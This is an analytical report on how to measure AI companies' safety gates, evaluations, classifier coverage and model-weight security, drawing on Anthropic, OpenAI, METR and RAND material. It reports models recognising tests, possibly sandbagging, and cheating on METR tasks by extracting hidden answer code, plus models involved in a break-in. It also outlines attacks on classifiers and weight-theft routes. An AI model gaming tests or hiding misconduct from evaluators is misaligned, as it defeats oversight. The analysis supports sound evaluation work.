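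If a company counts the audit as required evidence, it could follow that rule perfectly and still have gate coverage close to zero for new internal models. The order Anthropic chose is defensible, because staff learn about a model by working with it and the company can withdraw an internal model more easily than a public one. But an AI agent can do a lot in a reasonable period. If 20 agents run around the clock and the audit takes 30 days, the model accumulates 14,400 agent hours before the audit is complete. Exposure before audit, measured in agent hours, would be a better metric for this type of gate than a yes or no.

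Anthropic did not replace the retired alignment goal. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still expects to be doing systematic alignment audits consistently by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. Its August 2026 risk report also has a section on review before internal deployment, so retiring the goal does not mean that Anthropic has stopped this review.

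Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, adds a check after the fact. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks significantly above those it has already analysed in public. It also promises to review whether its earlier decisions to deploy such models internally still look reasonable. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model, so if the determination comes two months after first use, Anthropic can publish three months after first use and still be on time.

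In November 2026 Anthropic added a gate, on a trial basis, between one model and the next. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Staff can use the model for safety and security research during the wait if the company has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model and is simple to measure. It is harder to decide which research counts as safety research, and Anthropic makes that decision itself.

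### What the law might require

Companies wrote these gates for themselves, and lawmakers then drew on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls this framework weaker than Anthropic's main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the most important gate for internal models is in the main policy, which Anthropic can change more easily than the compliance framework.

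Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessment, outside testing and limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they start training a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Regulators could block training or internal use as well as a commercial release. Mynavi News reports that a company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that the regulator could extend this period.

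Under such a law, an inspector would need most of the rows in the list of decisions above, with a date for each. The proposal would also make a missed internal gate a legal matter instead of a departure from company policy.

### When reviewers never say no

In the illustrative quarter, the reviewers approved all 19 proposals that reached them. Every model may have been ready, or the reviewers may approve whatever they see. If a working gate normally stops one proposal in ten, it would let 19 in a row through about 14 per cent of the time (0.9^19). Reviewers who approve everything would always let all 19 through, so this result is about seven times as likely with them as with a working gate.

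But good teams learn what reviewers want and fix problems before submitting anything. If that reduces stops to one in 50, a working gate would stop nothing in 68 per cent of quarters, so one clean quarter is weak evidence of whether the gate works. Two years of unbroken approvals at the same pace would be more suspicious, because even at that stop rate, 152 approvals in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. These calculations assume that the decisions are independent, which they rarely are when the same people review similar models.

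A company can learn more by testing the gate itself. Someone outside the review team could submit a proposal with a serious gap, such as results from the wrong checkpoint, and see whether the reviewers notice. Anthropic had a related problem with a process for checking its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company stopped running the process routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later run on a sample also flagged nothing. The process may have been redundant or bad at finding violations, and planting known violations in the data would help show which.

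When OpenAI pulled back its unreleased model, it corrected an earlier decision to let people use it. A company should also count withdrawals like this, but separately from proposals that reviewers stop, because the exposure has already happened by the time a model is withdrawn.

Reviewers can also require stronger safeguards or limit a release, rather than simply approve or reject it. OpenAI had to strengthen the safeguards for GPT‑6 Astra, and it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release before making a Mythos model more widely available. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A limited release still widens access and needs its own evidence, as the unauthorized use of Mythos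 Preview through a contractor showed.

A delay is better evidence of a working gate when the company loses revenue or a competitive lead because of it, but such delays are still hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic says that it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter also concedes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore fairly credible, but outsiders can't confirm its length.

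Testing a model does not necessarily oblige a company to stop. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models in two situations: when it has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and it cannot yet do the same. The company argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on model releases, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

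Anthropic later delayed pre-training, which suggests that a company may stop without having firmly promised to. But setting reviewers a target for refusals would be a mistake, because teams would soon learn to submit weak proposals for them to reject. It is more useful to record the planned date, the evidence missing on that date and what changed before approval, so that readers can tell a delay for safety from one caused by a late product.

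## How far the tests and safeguards behind a gate can be relied on

Gate coverage measures whether the required test results arrived before each release, so a useless test that finishes on time counts as much as a good one. A company can therefore have full coverage and still know little about its models.

In the illustrative quarter, 17 of the 20 decisions had complete evidence. Suppose someone rereads those 17 files and finds that in four, every recent model passes the main test with nearly full marks, and in two more, the result flips when the scoring rule changes. Then 11 of the 20 decisions (55 per cent) would have evidence that could have settled the question.

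Reviewers often approve a dangerous model on the condition that it has safeguards. They then need to know whether the safeguards run on all traffic and how often they fail when they run.

### What the tests cover and how hard the testers try

Testers look for the dangers on their list, and the summary of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists four: sabotage by AI models, automated research, production of known chemical or biological weapons, and production of novel ones. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August edition still leaves cyberattacks out of the core threats, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

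A company can weaken a gate by rewording its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, it now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Test results that fall below the new threshold might therefore have exceeded the old one. When a threshold changes, a company should report results against both versions. thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

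Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model that can do a task may still fail it because it refuses, the prompt is poor or it lacks the right tools. For its test of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software.

The trend in a model's score is a better measure of elicitation than hours of effort, because testers can use those hours badly. If a model scores 30 per cent at first, 42 after a week of work on prompts and tools, and 43 after two weeks, the testers are probably near its limit. If the third score is 54, they stopped too early, and the company should treat 54 as a minimum for what the model can do.

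### Saturated and faulty tests

A test is saturated when models already score so high that a better model can't score noticeably higher. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research are saturated.

Tests that still show differences between models can disagree about how large those differences are. Anthropic's internal Model 2 is about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, with wide error bars, a gap that thezvi equates with roughly a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Reviewers who looked only at the index would treat Model 2 as a small update.

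Tests can also contain mistakes. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Two months later, it described a modelling mistake and said that correcting it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A correction of that size could move a model from 12 hours to 9.6, back under a ten-hour threshold.

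A sound test can become unreliable when its questions leak into training data, because a model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked this way, according to a review that the company had Mythos 5 write of part of the August report.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen this in some scenarios and says it may be more common than its researchers believe. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps because a person told it to or to improve its chances of being deployed.

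Companies can count the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be being tested. Suppose this happens in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the model misbehaves in none of those but in 24 of the other 800. The overall rate of misconduct is 2.4 per cent, but the rate in the 800 runs is 3 per cent, which is probably a better guide to real use. If the model also recognised the test in another 300 runs without mentioning it, and behaved well in all of them, the rate in the remaining 500 would be 4.8 per cent. The count is therefore a minimum for how often the model recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its ways of measuring test awareness are imperfect.

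More realistic tests should help. However, thezvi points out that test awareness reduces the reliability of the results more if a model is dangerously misaligned, since that model has the most reason to behave well under observation.

### Three values for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on scoring. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT‑5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

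| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a defect. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a different task from the one METR set. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

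The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The intervals don't include the uncertainty about which scoring rule is right, because each is calculated as if its own rule were correct.

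How a company should act on such a spread depends on the gate's threshold. If the gate requires stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above four hours, the company can require them, because all three values and the lower ends of both intervals are above four hours. If the threshold is 50 hours, the model passes under the first scoring rule and fails under the other two, so the choice of rule determines the result. The company should then record the test as inconclusive and count the evidence as missing. Until someone repairs the faulty tasks and runs them again, it should apply the safeguards it would need if the model had crossed the threshold.

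Choosing the scoring rule before testing also helps. METR had a standard method, so there is more reason to use 11.3 hours as the headline figure than either of the other two. But a rule that works when cheating is rare can stop working when cheating is common, so the plan should include a rate of cheating above which nobody relies on the score.

METR instead based its judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This approach is reasonable and the conclusion may well be right, but some of the decisive evidence came from the company under evaluation.

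METR took some comfort from the cheating, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch and report such open misconduct, it would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A fall in detected misconduct therefore doesn't show by itself whether models are behaving better or hiding their misconduct better.

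The following month, versions of GPT‑5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Kumari, OpenAI reported that the models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to obtain information about it. This resembles the behaviour METR had seen on a smaller scale, so a gate should cover the cheating rate as well as capability.

### How much traffic a safeguard covers and how often it fails

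For a safeguard, coverage is the share of traffic it runs on, and effectiveness is the share of dangerous requests it stops when it runs. A dangerous request gets through unless the safeguard both runs and works, so:

unprotected share = 1 − coverage × effectiveness

Suppose a classifier runs on 98 per cent of traffic and stops 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks. It then stops 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 per cent, of all dangerous requests, and 6.9 per cent get through.

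| Illustrative case | Coverage | Effectiveness | Unprotected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 98% | 95% | 6.9% |
| Better classifier | 98% | 99% | 3.0% |
| Classifier on all traffic | 100% | 95% | 5.0% |
| Both improvements | 100% | 99% | 1.0% |

At 98 per cent coverage, even a perfect classifier would leave 2 per cent unprotected. One team usually improves the classifier and another extends its coverage, so a single combined figure would not show which team has work to do.

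The formula assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly over all traffic, which may not be true. If attackers learn of the unprotected route and send half of their requests through it, the classifier stops only 47.5 per cent of all their requests (0.5 × 0.95), even though it still covers 98 per cent of ordinary traffic. The formula also treats each request as a single attempt, so it understates the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed.

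Companies often add a second safeguard, such as a review of logged conversations. If blocking and review each miss 5 per cent of traffic independently, only 0.25 per cent escapes both. If one fault switches off both for the same 5 per cent of traffic, all of that 5 per cent escapes, which is twenty times as much. A fault of this kind caused the gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report.

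### Eleven months without a classifier

The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A software setting meant only for internal use caused it by switching off both the blocking and the logging by the biological-weapons classifiers, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

About 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them. The Next Web quotes the report as saying that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", the less sophisticated of the two kinds of would-be weapon makers that Anthropic considers. The report adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor.

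Anthropic's February report came out while the gap was open. It described classifiers that the company had tested through bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and other red-teaming (simulated attacks), as well as manual vetting of users who were exempt from the classifiers. The tests were evidence of how well the classifiers worked, but they did not show how much traffic the classifiers covered. None of the contractors' traffic was covered, so all of it was unprotected however well the classifiers worked.

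Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the problem after publishing the February report. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains what led to the discovery. Anthropic then used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the period.

| Transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
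|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

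That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which the company could estimate by planting known examples or having staff read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. It also depends on how many problems remain in the red-teaming group, since a clean sample of 30 is compatible with problems in up to about one in ten of the 378. Red-teaming would also have been good cover, because Anthropic says a red-teaming job at a vendor would have given a threat actor the access he needed. Clubic describes these exercises as the work of internal teams, which would make an infiltrator less likely.

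Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and admits that its February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. This may be the most useful sentence in the disclosure, because Anthropic treats one coverage failure as evidence about how it measures coverage.

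The gap might not have shown up in an overall coverage figure. If Anthropic's models had handled 50 billion exchanges in those eleven months (an invented total), the 133 million would be 0.27 per cent of them, and the company could have reported coverage of 99.7 per cent. A company needs a separate coverage figure for each route to the model, including those used by staff, contractors, testers and partners.

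The denominator for each route should come from the servers that run the models, because the classifier's logs contain only the traffic it checked.

An easier check is to send every route, each day, a harmless phrase that the classifier always blocks. If the phrase gets through, something is wrong with that route. Engineers test alarms and backups this way, and here the test might have found the gap in a day.

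### Tests of whether a safeguard holds

Measuring a safeguard's effectiveness requires attacking it, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with participants in its bug bounties between April and September. The comparison used eight bounty questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

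There is good evidence that the system is a stronger attacker than the best human. The 24 pairs are not independent, because the same eight questions recur and successive classifiers probably share weaknesses. But even counting only the eight questions, a system no better than the best human would win all of them about once in 256 tries.

The automated attacker's success suggests that the bug bounties had made the classifiers look more robust than they are against a well-equipped opponent. It is not evidence that the classifiers are strong, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rate at which attacks succeeded, and a better attacker normally finds more weaknesses. A metric such as "no successful attack in six weeks of bounty" also loses much of its value once a machine can do better in two days. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, and says elsewhere in the same roadmap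 that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often attacks recover a model's protected reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before it answers, which a rival could use to train its own model. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt had an average success rate of 54.0 per cent against GPT‑6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT‑6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

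A strength of OpenAI's automated red-teaming was that the attackers could adapt to the defence. *The Distillation Game*, a 2026 paper on defences that make a model's outputs less useful for training another, tested such defences against both passive and adaptive opponents. The adaptive opponents recovered substantially more capability on two sets of mathematics problems. Against them, much of the apparent advantage of resource-intensive defences over a lightweight one also disappeared, so a weak test can lead a company to choose the wrong defence as well as to overrate the one it has.

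The fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but both the model and its safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures don't show how much the new safeguards contributed. OpenAI could find out by testing the new model with the old safeguards.

The average attack success rate can hide an attack that always works. If one of 500 equally weighted kinds of attack succeeded every time and the rest never did, the average would be 0.2 per cent. A company should therefore report the success rate of the best attack alongside the average.

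Even a low attack success rate allows some successes when there are many attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract protected reasoning, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts. OpenAI said that the attempts were not necessarily successful and gave no success rate. If each request had the same chance of success as an attack in OpenAI's test, about 8,600 would succeed at the old rate and 32 at the new one. Real requests may succeed much more or less often than the test attacks, so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

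### When a company tests its own safeguards

A company that tests its own safeguard chooses the attackers and the budget, and decides when to stop and whether to publish. The result can be too favourable even if the company doesn't cheat, because its testers tend to share the designers' assumptions about where attacks will come from. Outsiders found related weaknesses in OpenAI's protection of its models' reasoning, and the company confirmed them.

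The company also decides what counts as the safeguard. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that it had red-teamed one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system. The component may work while the connections around it fail, as they did on the feedback platforms.

The more access and freedom to publish reviewers have, the more an outside review helps. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but could not check whether a classifier was running.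 They expect different terms for future work because Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

METR had more access to GPT‑5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions. It supports the arrangement as a step forward but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

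Competitors can run their own safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of doing so in August 2025. A rival has little reason to be lenient and brings tests that the developer did not design. But the exercise covered only released models, and a developer may be reluctant to let a rival test internal routes like the ones where Anthropic's classifiers were not running. An independent evaluator with access to server records could check directly whether classifiers cover those routes.

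## Security levels for model weights

A classifier stops nothing once someone has copied the model's weights, even if it runs on every route to the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) still provides the most widely used scale for how well a company protects its weights. It lists 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights), sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level to match each class.

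RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and generally listed an attack vector only if they found a real case of its use or several experts vouched for it. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins.

The experts also rated how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These scores helped determine the security level at which a defence first appears. For example, if a vector scores 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, measures against it first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

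| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and "spray and pray" attacks on anyone | Multifactor login, access limited to what each person needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
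| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines the first four levels as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist.

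### From a list of measures to a level

The easiest metric to take from this scale, the share of a level's measures that a company has in place, is misleading because attackers can choose where to attack. RAND warns that extra spending on defending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that a thief can still steal a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights when security is otherwise comprehensive.

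A better method follows the routes. The company lists every way an attacker of the relevant class could reach the weights, maps its controls to the steps on each route and has testers try them. An attacker has to get past every step on a route, but needs only one route, so:

route strength = strongest class of attacker that at least one step on the route stops

security level = lowest route strength

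Suppose a company aims for SL3, turns RAND's measures into 100 checkable controls, and has 95 of them in place. Its testers then try five routes to the weights.

| Illustrative route | What the testers found | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in from the internet | Software on the weight servers blocked their code | SL3 |
| Stolen employee login | A second employee refused the request for access | SL3 |
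| Compromised supplier | The supplier's account could not reach the weights | SL3 |
| Entry to the data centre | Guards and locked cages stopped them | SL3 |
| Old checkpoint on a research server | Any employee could copy it | SL2 |

The old checkpoint keeps the whole system at SL2, because one disgruntled employee could steal a usable model. Even without the other four missing controls, such as an overdue training course, every route to the weights has two independent layers of protection. Fixing only the checkpoint would bring the company to SL3 with 96 per cent of its controls in place, whereas fixing only the other four would leave it at SL2 with 99 per cent.

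The formula is somewhat crude. Three moderately hard steps in a row may stop an attacker who could get past any one of them, and one stolen administrator's account may get an attacker past several steps at once. The formula also ignores repeated attempts, as do RAND's feasibility scores, which are for a single operation. An untested route has no strength to enter in the formula, so a company that did not test the data centre could report only "at most SL2". Without the words "at most", a company could improve its reported level by testing less.

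RAND considers five environments: training, research, internal deployment, the public API and installations on another organisation's premises. A company could report a level for each and use the lowest as its overall level. In the example, the research environment is at SL2 and the others may well be at SL3, so the security team would start with research.

Distillation is one of the 38 vectors, but it fits poorly in a score set by the weakest route. Six firms based in China ran the distillation campaigns that American agencies warned about, targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If companies scored this route as strictly as the others, it might hold all four developers below SL3. But distillation produces an imitation of a model rather than a copy, and isolating the weights does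 little to prevent it. Scoring distillation separately would be more useful than including it in the overall score or leaving it out without saying so.

### A standard for the top level

RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for the top level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with participants from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

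The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It repeats NIST's text for each control it covers and adds what SL5 would need beyond it, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see the difference. As updated in June 2026, the draft has 43 controls in ten families.

Those 43 are only the controls that take longest to put in place. A company can change a password rule in a day, but it can't quickly add electromagnetic shielding to a finished data centre. Chip makers need years to develop security features, and customers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. Thorough staff vetting also needs an organisation to carry it out. The draft therefore starts with facilities, hardware and people. A company that met all 43 controls would still have most of the ordinary work of SL5 to do.

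The design centres on "weight enclaves", small zones inside a network that has no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from removing the weights even if every other measure fails, and larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

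The project aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for companies to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be late, since the project's home page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that on the default path AI systems will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Other standards leave gaps in the same places. In the summer of 2026, NIST published a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment's electromagnetic emissions, except for classified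 sites. It also recommends an overlay on NIST's controls, so there is some agreement about the method.

### What developers claim

Developers rarely claim a RAND level outright. Anthropic uses its own scale and activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company added more than 100 controls and that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need. The report's list of attackers is more informative than these figures, which measure effort.

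ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and untargeted attacks by states. Anthropic excludes from the standard's scope states that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

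Despite the matching number, ASL-3 falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3 by RAND's definitions. SL3 covers insiders in general, but ASL-3 excludes the employees with the best opportunity to copy the weights. Anthropic has measures that would hinder those employees, such as approval by a second person and limits on outgoing data, but it does not promise that these are enough. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, and any one of those exceptions could be the easiest way to steal the weights.

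Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, reports that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 is not designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI's framework at the time contained no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that framework. Nevo is not a neutral judge, because he led RAND's study and wants a national programme to reach SL5.

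Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories set a security goal that names the attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Companies can define those groups differently. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes two kinds of insider. Goals are easier to compare if they give a RAND class for each group and list the exclusions beside it.

### Anthropic's trial of isolated working

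Whether a company can reach the higher levels depends partly on how much the security measures would slow its researchers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It moved the deadline for a trial from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements first.

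In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the trial's goal. It had built prototype environments that showed how its main workflows would look under extreme security, and had run real workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It plans to put some models into use in isolated environments "in the near future".

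This is real progress given the earlier doubt, but the prototypes did not include matching physical security, which the SL5 Standard puts first. Anthropic also did not publish how much the prototypes reduced productivity. That figure would help other companies more than the news that the trial took place, because they hesitate in large part for fear of losing speed. A company could measure the loss by giving similar tasks to teams inside and outside the isolated environment and comparing how long they take.

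Anthropic writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", but its broader security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. That target is sensible for managing a large programme, but as a measure of protection it has the same flaw as the 95 per cent in the example, because the unfinished improvements may include the one that would close the open route.

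### Secrets that are not in the weights

A company could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose the methods it used to train them. In July 2026 RAND researchers published a second scale, for protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories and proposes five cumulative security levels, matched to five levels of attacker capability as in the earlier scale.

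Weights are enormous files, so a company can watch for large transfers and slow them down, but an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The main defence for insights is therefore compartmentalization, which means limiting each person to the secrets their work requires. At the third level, companies formally classify and separate their insights. Researchers used to open discussion would probably resent the restrictions on travel and remote work that the top two levels may bring.

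Recent cases show why a score that covers only weights is too narrow. An OpenAI engineer is accused of bugging a company conference room, but OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The Indian Express reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It also reports that a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, says it reached Anthropic Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. All three cases would matter for an insight level but might not change the level for weights.

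### How much evidence supports a level

These levels are hard to check against real thefts. The second *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the best-known intrusions of 2026 don't clearly change that. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code, which OpenAI says is stored apart from the weights. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) describes access to the model, not copying of its weights. RAND, however, counts one known leak, arguably two, of a leading model of its time, and cites news stories about models from Meta and Mistral.

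The absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public. If each theft had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, five thefts would all remain secret about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

The levels rest mostly on expert judgment. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones. A claim of SL4 therefore depends more on which experts the company asked than a claim of SL2 does.

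The judgments can also go out of date. RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024, and Hacktron's three researchers have since used a commercial AI model to get inside OpenAI. If AI lets a small group do what once took a crime syndicate, the measures that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant for. A reported level should include the date of the threat assessment it is based on.

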